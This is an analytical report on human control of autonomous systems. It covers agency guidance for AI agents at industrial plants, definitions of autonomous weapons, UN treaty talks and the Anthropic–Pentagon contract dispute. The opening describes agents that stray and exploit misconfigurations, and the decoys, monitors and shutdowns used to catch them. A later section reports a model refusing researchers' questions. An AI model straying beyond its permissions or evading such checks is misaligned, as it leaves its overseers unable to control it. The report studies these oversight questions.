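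The ten voluntary practices include giving agents clear written limits but do not rely on agents obeying them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend minimal access, a strict list of permitted network connections and a quick way to shut agents down. They tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also suggest planting decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed. After an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agent. This resembles the rule that a plant's trip should stay tripped until a person resets it.

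ASD's ACSC and partners including CISA and the NSA advised designers and deployers on the risks of AI agents in May, before the October guidance that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the first government effort to do so. The October guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and says only that some practices may apply to those that deploy them. Its definition also excludes incidents caused by prompt injection, because it counts the attacker's text as an instruction. That distinction helps a laboratory find out whether its model or an attacker was at fault, but a plant owner needs to prevent an agent from wrongly opening a valve in either case.

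### How much operators delegate today

The reinforcement-learning systems at Yokkaichi and Fadhili are the clearest published cases of AI directly controlling a plant, but their tasks are too narrow to be evidence about language-model agents.

Surveys provide broader but less precise evidence. Help Net Security reports that about a quarter of AI tools in live use can write back to plant control systems, which suggests that direct connections are already fairly common. The figure does not show how many of these tools are agents, how many act without approval, or whether they write a maintenance date or a valve setting. ASD's ACSC reports, without giving numbers, that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, but it advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

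Aldasoro and Desai describe their payment experiments as a first step and call for real-world pilots. They recommend keeping a human in the loop, particularly for high-stakes decisions. Simple decisions about small, non-urgent payments are already automatic, but they follow predefined rules.

Official counts may also miss what Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, staff using AI tools without approval or records. An engineer might ask a public chatbot to write part of a PLC program and then install the code by hand. The plant's records would show no AI connected to its controls, even though a language model had written some of the code that controls a valve.

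## Autonomous weapons and the rules on human control

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of war applies to them as it does to any weapon, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about whether that law is enough and about which weapons count as autonomous.

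### Three definitions

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank targets and time the shot by itself, but it attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

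In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, similarly defined autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

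A group of government experts has been working on a third definition at the United Nations in Geneva. Its 2026 draft described weapons that can "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that the chair restored "identify" after an earlier draft left it out. Some delegates worried that the extra word would narrow the definition, so the chair added a paragraph to address their concern. The chair also removed the text defining "lethal".

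The table applies the three wordings to some real weapons. The entries are interpretations, not official rulings. A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | UN experts' 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Autonomous |
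| Landmine | Not covered | A rudimentary autonomous weapon | Doubtful |
| Harpy, a loitering munition that seeks radars | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Early Switchblade 600, a loitering munition flown by an operator | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

The definitions differ most over landmines. A mine selects its victim without human intervention, and the ICRC regards mines as an early warning of what happens when nobody can limit a weapon's effects. The US directive excludes mines by name. Under the UN draft, whether mines are covered depends on whether a pressure plate can "identify" anything. A very strict reading of that word might even exclude Phalanx, which assesses objects only by their speed and course. Mines already have their own treaties, so they would still be regulated if a new treaty left them out.

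Loitering munitions vary too much for any of these definitions to treat them as a single category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* compares several models. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. The operator of an early Switchblade 600 flew it to a chosen target and gave up control only for the final dive. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The Altius's category therefore depends on how its owner uses it and can't be determined by inspecting the drone.

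The US distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also blurred, because an operator may select a "specific target group" as well as a single target. The directive gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones after such a formation, which scatters before they arrive. The directive does not settle whether drones that then search the area for individual tanks are attacking the group the operator selected or choosing targets themselves.

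### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the original 2012 directive, and it is also true of the 2023 revision. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon.

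Under this standard, a person can exercise judgement well before the weapon fires. A captain who checks for friendly aircraft and then puts Phalanx in automatic mode has arguably done so, even if nobody examines the incoming missile before Phalanx fires at it.

Other parts of the directive are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Its displays must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Clearer displays might have prevented the Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 in 2003, when an officer apparently lost track of which mode the batteries were in.

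A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they check the test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

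An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The directive does not specify how much retraining of a neural network would count as a substantial change.

### The exemption for defensive systems

Weapons like Phalanx and Patriot do not need the senior review when used for local defence. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that protect occupied bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against very fast attacks or attacks by many weapons at once. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Testing, training and legal review are still compulsory, and commanders need specific approval before using an exempt weapon for a purpose outside the exemption.

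The exemption applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. It does not cover an automatic gun that shoots at soldiers on foot, but aircraft count as equipment even when people are inside them. Both friendly aircraft that Patriot destroyed in 2003 would have been materiel targets.

The exemption also relies on human supervision. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, but against a fast missile skimming the sea, the operator may have only a few seconds to do so. Much of the safety therefore has to come from limiting what the weapon can attack. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship has few opportunities to attack the wrong thing, at least on the open sea.

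Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It also urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers.

### Was the directive revised?

The January 2023 version is the latest available to the public. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year afterward. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but no new version seems to have appeared publicly by early December. It is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished an update without announcing it.

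The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems. Neither aim determines whether an update would loosen the senior review. The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer.

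An update to the directive would also have to deal with AI that doesn't fire weapons itself. Just Security notes that contractors are promoting AI agents that would plan operations and propose them to commanders. The directive regulates weapon systems, so it is unclear how it would apply to an agent that draws up a list of targets for people to approve.

### What the UN experts agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on mines and one on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

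In 2023 the members asked the expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant the experts could write rules without deciding whether these would be legally binding. By September 2025, 42 states had declared the draft good enough to start negotiations. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

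Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) summarises the result of the talks. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, and it includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. This does not imply that a person must approve each attack.

The draft went further than the final report. In comments published before the final session, the ICRC (2026) supported a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also welcomed practical measures for human control, and requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report dropped those four requirements after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes. The final report also removed references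 to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, and narrowed its scope from international law in general to the law of war.

These cuts could affect whether a state accepts a weapon that uses a neural network to pick targets. If the network is accurate in tests but its designers cannot explain its choices, the lack of explanation could have been a reason to reject the weapon under the draft. Under the final text, the main question is whether a military can use the weapon lawfully, and a state may conclude from the tests that it can.

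Governments interpret even the remaining words on human control differently. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that these words create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners want a stronger standard, which they call meaningful human control. No treaty contains the phrase, but it usually means that people must understand what a weapon will do and be able to direct and stop it. The expert group's drafts instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is closer to the US wording.

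On the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, soldiers had the authority and equipment to stop a Patriot launch. Patriot would therefore have met a rule that required only a means of stopping the weapon, but it would have failed one that required the person in charge to understand the weapon's current mode. The second rule is hard to write into a treaty because understanding depends on training and displays as much as on the weapon itself, and an inspector could check for a stop button far more easily.

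Meaningful human control over Phalanx would have to come mostly from the decision to switch it to automatic. A loitering munition that searches for targets over a town for hours is harder to justify this way, because the person who launches it cannot know who will be near a target by the time it strikes.

### The November conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

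According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the compromise lets the expert group continue developing an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. The members could still reject that recommendation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a treaty remained possible. The ICRC considered the mandate a missed opportunity.

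Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the weapons convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and the Assembly does not need consensus. Countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines also went outside the convention in the 1990s, after talks under it produced only restrictions. They got their treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

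### The arguments for and against a treaty

Supporters argue that people must make the judgements the law of war requires, and that they cannot do so without knowing what a weapon will attack. In a joint statement before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots warned of indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and killings for which nobody would be accountable. They also wanted rules in place before armies came to depend on the weapons. The UN human rights office added that armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that target people.

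Opponents reply that existing law already forbids unlawful attacks by any weapon. Turkey's delegate told the experts that their work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. The United States has also argued that automation can protect civilians. Its 2018 working paper for the expert group described how automated targeting could make attacks more precise. Russia argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

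There is little public evidence for either argument about accuracy. Published tests of offensive autonomous weapons in realistic conditions are scarce, and it is hard to confirm even whether these weapons have been used. Ukrainian intelligence said Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can use AI to choose and attack targets, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how others see Russian weapons. A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drones acted autonomously.

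The legal argument depends heavily on where and for how long the weapon is used. A commander who activates a weapon for ten minutes over open water can reasonably predict what it might hit, and existing law can work much as it does for other weapons. That prediction is far less reliable over a city or across several hours. Existing law would still prohibit the attack if the commander could not limit its effects, but each government would decide for itself whether this was the case. A treaty with fixed limits on area, duration and targets would leave governments less discretion.

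Existing defensive systems are not the main obstacle to an agreement. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others to targets that are "military objectives by nature". An incoming missile clearly qualifies, so navies could keep Phalanx. Patriot could also stay in use against missiles and military aircraft, but its crew would have to limit automatic fire where airliners might be present. Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and restrict the rest. Patriot's all-or-none automatic mode might then need changes, depending on how a treaty defined control. Governments that think existing law is sufficient would not require changes to either system.

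### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the disagreement over human control spread from treaties to a software contract. Anthropic had loosened its terms to let the US military use its Claude models more widely, but still prohibited their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account, Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th.

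On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued.

A contract with Anthropic's prohibition on "lethal autonomous warfare" would have been stricter than US policy, because Directive 3000.09 allows any autonomous weapon that passes its reviews and complies with the law. "Any lawful use" could therefore include a weapon with no human supervision. It is less clear how the prohibition would have applied to supervised defences such as Patriot, since "lethal autonomous warfare" is not a category in the directive.

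Both sides based their case partly on reliability. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued AI is not yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon feared that a model with built-in restrictions might refuse to work during an operation. Its evidence included no case of a weapon failing to fire, but the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), mentions that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms.

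The courts have disagreed, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Steptoe explains that the first law requires a hostile motive, which Anthropic did not have, while the appeals court held that the second requires only a reasonable fear of risk. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought this went too far. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that Congress meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly restricting its product.

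Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December, and the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude in the meantime.

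Other suppliers have limits too. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon rule out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI and Anthropic may have been treated differently because of contract details or enforcement. The appeals court's majority stressed that Anthropic could build its restrictions into the model. Under the June memorandum, agencies must now make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, which would make it harder for any supplier to enforce such a limit.

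### Nuclear launch

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because ground radars showed nothing and he doubted that the United States would attack with so few missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had misled the satellites. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary of their meeting. The pledge includes no means of verification and does not cover the automated warnings that might inform a leader's decision. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree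 on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), which is a broader but much vaguer commitment than the one on nuclear launch.

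## Whether today's automation is a precedent for autonomous AI

Governments that promise human control over AI already have systems that fire missiles and settle payments without a person approving each launch or payment. Supporters of autonomous AI treat these systems as a precedent for giving AI similar freedom. Critics respond that human operators watch these systems, which they treat as a precedent for supervising AI. How far either comparison holds depends on the system, because an automatic safety shutdown and a target-seeking drone have little in common beyond acting without approval.

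### Five systems compared

The trip, Patriot and the payment queue in this table follow fixed rules. The drone uses a trained model to choose targets from camera images. The water-plant agent is a hypothetical language model that can read the plant's documents and send commands to its pumps and valves.

| System | Range of inputs | Listed actions | Time for a veto | Reversibility | Scale of one error |
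|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety trip | One or a few readings | Yes: it shuts a valve or stops a pump | None | People can usually restart the plant | One plant and its neighbours |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Radar tracks and IFF replies | Yes: it launches or holds fire | Seconds | None after impact | Usually one aircraft |
| RTGS queue | Balances, and messages in a fixed format | Yes: it settles, holds or rejects a payment | Until the payment settles | None after settlement, unless the recipient sends the money back | One payment, or a country's large payments if the software fails |
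| Target-seeking drone | Anything its camera might see | Yes, but nobody can list everything it might mistake for a target | Minutes at best, none if an enemy jams its radio link | None after a strike | One strike, or many if other drones share the fault |
| AI agent at a water plant | Readings, logs, emails and manuals | Only if its permissions are narrow | Minutes to hours, if someone notices | People can reopen a valve but cannot recall water that customers have drunk | One town, or many if other plants use the same model |

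Real drones are close to the one in the table. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine that can complete an attack by itself after a person selects the target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) later reported that drones there are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators.

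A system can be acceptable despite a weakness in one feature. A safety trip happens too fast for anyone to veto, and a settled payment is final, but few people object to either, because the inputs are narrow and engineers have listed every possible action. The drone has a short list of actions but no limit on what it may encounter, and the agent may have no limit on its actions or on what it encounters.

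### A difference of degree

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argued in an April 2025 talk that autonomous weapons are nothing new. Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* reports the argument, which has three premises:

1. For decades, machines have attacked targets without a person approving each shot. Luckey's examples include Aegis, the guns that protect ships at close range, and missiles that home in on radars.
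2. Countries depend on these machines and will not give them up.
3. Autonomous AI differs from them only in degree.

Luckey concludes that it makes no sense to reject autonomous weapons as a category, and that people should judge each use separately. Anduril sells such weapons, so Luckey has an interest in the conclusion, but the first premise is true. Payment systems also support it. The euro area's T2 settles about €1.9 trillion on an average day, and no central-bank official approves the individual payments.

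The third premise also has some support. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recommends treating autonomy as a sliding scale, since engineers have no clear technical line between "automated" and "autonomous". But the paper does not conclude that everything on the scale deserves the same treatment, and differences in degree can justify different rules, as they do for driving speeds. The paper's proposed definition leaves the level of autonomy blank, partly so that lawmakers can ban in advance the weapons that would probably be illegal to use.

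Critics reply that the older machines had narrow inputs, a fixed list of actions and tested limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Aegis and Patriot run on if-then rules, so engineers can in principle trace why a given input led to a given output. A trained model has no such rules, and it can fail without warning when conditions change. The group's example is Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects of interest in images. Its vision software was trained mainly on data gathered during the war in Afghanistan. When the US military tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022, it was little help until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

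Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, would regulate weapons according to this difference. Their rules would cover a system that needs machine learning to work, helps to decide on the use of force, and carries risks from that learning, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. The rules would apply whether or not a person approves each attack. The covered systems include Maven, although people choose what to do with the targets it finds. A purely rule-based Patriot in automatic mode would not be covered, even though its computer can launch by itself, so under this approach it is hardly a precedent for learned weapons.

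Supporters of the precedent can answer that the old limits have failed in use. Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a Tornado met them, and Hawley attributes the two friendly-fire losses of 2003 to a mixture of human and machine failures. In Spain, relays with fixed settings helped bring down a national grid. These cases show that critics can overstate how well engineers understood the older systems, but they also make those systems a worse precedent. If engineers misjudged machines with narrow inputs and few possible actions, they are likely to misjudge machines with wider inputs more often.

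Despite these failures, fixed rules are easier to correct than a trained model. The British inquiry could identify the faulty criteria in Patriot, and engineers could rewrite them without the side effects that retraining can cause.

This argument therefore depends on the range of inputs and the list of actions, and it is strongest where both are narrow. Even some supporters accept a limit of this kind. The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column, proposes extending the existing weapons control statuses to autonomous weapons. Under this proposal, a commander could let the weapons attack under "weapons free" or "weapons tight" in the Taiwan Strait during a declared war, where most large ships would be military. In central Tehran, the weapons would be under "weapons hold", and a person would have to authorise each attack.

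*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws a similar boundary, though it argues against letting machines decide whom to kill in ground combat. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. On a street, however, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos regards the difficulty of telling these apart as a permanent limit of AI. A few difficult examples cannot establish that, but they do illustrate how many more situations the tests would have to cover for a weapon used on a street.

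Luckey's conclusion that each use needs its own assessment is reasonable, but Aegis is little help in assessing a drone over a city. Similarly, an RTGS system settles valid payment instructions that banks have sent, so it is a precedent for automating settlement but does not show that an AI agent can safely decide whom a bank should pay.

### Supervision as the condition

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons start from some of the same machines but emphasise the people watching them. In 2020 Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to be within the bounds of meaningful human control. It gave three reasons: they work within tight limits, they target munitions instead of people, and a person can override them. An argument for supervising AI follows:

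1. Existing automatic weapons are acceptable partly because people supervise them.
2. Autonomous AI could do at least as much harm.

Therefore, people must supervise autonomous AI in the same way.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, dispute the first premise. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems used by at least 60 countries, then examined five cases in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine International Flight 752 and the two Patriot cases of 2003. They describe the operator's job as both minimal and "impossibly complex", and conclude that supervision is often nominal because operators have too little time and information to question the computer.

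Requiring a person to approve each attack may not help much. Bode and Watts argue that if a crew has only a few seconds to decide, this requirement becomes in practice a brief chance to veto the attack.

Bode and Watts also argue that accepting such arrangements has lowered the standard for what counts as human control. No government announced this change, which came gradually as each upgrade gave the computer a little more to do. Since 1987, for example, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal force, but has never defined the phrase. Bode and Watts quote Hawley's view that "a warm body at the system's control station" is about enough to comply.

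Their evidence that supervision was nominal is good in the cases they studied, but they chose those cases because something had gone wrong, so the study cannot show how often operators prevented a mistake. Their claim about a lower standard is harder to test, because they infer it from what armed forces do. Armed forces may have accepted a smaller human role in missile defence only because missiles became faster, without intending to accept it elsewhere. According to Semafor, British officials are now considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One official's reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", an argument from competition that does not depend on air defence.

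Bode and Watts want a treaty to require more human supervision than current air defences provide. In their view, operators should understand the situation around them and how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses. Operators should also be able to question the system's choices and abort an attack.

A veto can still be useful when there is time to use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defences that must act faster would be exempt. The group says that people can barely begin to understand a situation in less than about three seconds, and that extra time helps less after about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers, which is weak evidence about identifying aircraft.

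The group also says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. By the inquiry's estimate, the crew had about 12 times the proposed minimum and still made the wrong decision. The group accepts that a delay makes good judgement possible but does not guarantee it. Because of the exemption, the rule would probably not affect Phalanx, or Patriot when it defends against ballistic missiles.

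A human veto is better suited to an agent at a water plant. If the agent proposes to drain a reservoir, an operator may have an hour to check the reason, and can still stop the pumps once they start. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly match supervision to the time available and the consequences. Except for the fastest electrical faults, they would have people watch steady operation and would require approval before operators restore or reconfigure a service. In an unexpected crisis, people would set the goals and limits, and AI would work only within them.

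*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) also varies human control with risk. Routine tasks could be fully automatic, moderately risky ones would need supervision, and in the riskiest, including autonomous weapons, AI could only support a human decision. Applied strictly, this scheme would prevent a ship from firing automatically at a missile that leaves its crew five seconds to decide, so risk alone is a poor guide to the right form of supervision.

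People can also exercise control before and after a machine acts. Liu and Xu count design and governance as part of human control, and The Blaze places the decisive judgement in the status a commander sets before a battle. Bode and Watts object that such earlier choices should not outweigh the operator's ability to judge a particular attack. Either position can be right, depending on the machine. Engineers make the only judgement a trip needs when they set it at 95 per cent, but nobody can make all the necessary judgements in advance for a drone that will search a town for hours.

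The case for live supervision depends on the time available and whether the action can be reversed, while the range of inputs determines how far settings can replace it. Jamming makes the drone a hard case. As Defence Connect reports, Luckey argues that an enemy can defeat remotely controlled weapons just by breaking the radio link. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that lost communications make the strongest military case for autonomy, but points out that they also remove the last chance to stop a mistake. Designers could preserve the veto by making a drone abandon its attack when it loses contact, but the enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link.

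The right to shut a system down is useful even if the shutdown comes too late to prevent the first error. An operator who stops a faulty agent after one wrong valve movement may prevent the next ten, but only if the errors happen one at a time.

### Whether AI could do better

Requiring fixed rules or human approval could lead to more deaths if a capable AI would make fewer mistakes. This argument holds only if AI handles some situations better than the rules or people it would replace, and keeps that advantage in situations nobody has tested. Luckey gives the example of a mine that can tell a school bus from a Russian armoured vehicle, and calls refusing such technology on principle an "abdication of responsibility".

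The mine is a good example because an ordinary mine has neither good judgement nor a supervisor. If the AI can only prevent explosions that the ordinary fuse would have caused, it can only reduce the number of explosions from a given mine. But armies might then lay mines in more places. Mines that spare nine out of ten civilian vehicles would still destroy twice as many as ordinary mines if an army put them on roads with 20 times the civilian traffic.

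Emil Michael, the US under secretary of war, has applied the argument to missile defence. In a March 2026 podcast reported by SecurityWeek, he imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what was coming, while an automatic response would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space. This is mainly an argument for speed. Patriot's automatic mode already provides it with fixed rules, so the example supports machine learning only if a trained model can also tell warheads from decoys more reliably.

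Tired people make mistakes that a machine might catch. Ramos describes the twentieth hour of a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, which hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had compared the reports and pointed out contradictions, but would still leave the decision to a person.

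Similar help could be valuable at a small water plant with nobody on duty at night. An unfamiliar chemical might enter the river without exceeding any limit in the plant's fixed rules. An agent that could read the laboratory results and the chemical's safety sheet might close the intake hours before an operator arrived. Stored water would keep the town supplied, and reopening the intake would be easy. The case for letting the agent change the chlorine dose is weaker, because people could drink the water before anyone noticed a mistake.

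The second premise is harder to establish, because good average performance does not establish a low upper limit on the rate of rare failures. Suppose a targeting model correctly identifies the aircraft in all 1,000 realistic tests. At 95 per cent confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 330. If it had judged each of the 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq in 2003 once at that rate, it would have misidentified about 120 of them, whereas Patriot shot down two. More tests would narrow the range, but Bode and Watts note that no test programme can cover every way a complex weapon might interact with its surroundings.

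Tuning can also make test results misleading. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly adjust a model to one test environment may make it perform worse in others, even those included in its original training data. A weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe might perform poorly in the tropics.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made reliability his central objection to fully autonomous weapons. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough to power them. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that, without proper oversight, these weapons could not be relied on for the critical judgement that professional troops show. Amodei and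 Michael therefore disagree more about when machines will be ready to fire by themselves, and who should decide, than about whether they ever should. Better models could resolve Amodei's objection, but only if there is evidence about their rare errors as well as their average scores.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 100 water plants face the same unfamiliar contamination. If each plant has its own operator, with a 5 per cent chance of responding wrongly, about five plants will make a mistake. If all 100 use one model with a 1 per cent chance of responding wrongly, the average falls to one plant, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none will make the mistake and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 will. Neighbouring towns could send water to five places, but probably not to 100.

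Using two independent models, each in 50 plants, would cut the chance that all 100 fail to one in 10,000, but raise the chance that at least 50 fail to about 2 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many failures the region could cope with. Fixed rules can also fail together, as relays did in Spain, but an AI agent with broad permissions could do more kinds of damage in every place at once.

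In war, one error may also trigger another. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre warned of "flash wars" that escalate faster than people can stop them, much as automated trading can make share prices collapse within minutes. A stock exchange can halt trading, but nobody has similar power to impose a pause on two enemies. Scharre's warning is a prediction, but such a war could happen even if every weapon were more accurate than the soldiers it replaced.

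The main argument for capable AI is that it can handle a wider range of inputs, since fixed rules cope badly with situations their designers did not imagine. Much of the argument against it concerns the damage a single error can do, especially where nobody can reverse the result. Using AI only as an adviser, as Ramos suggests, avoids giving it control of the weapon but relies on people to question its advice. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, in its introduction to an interview with Michael Horowitz, describes generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones. Commanders who use the same dashboard may all agree on the same wrong target and take their agreement as confirmation.
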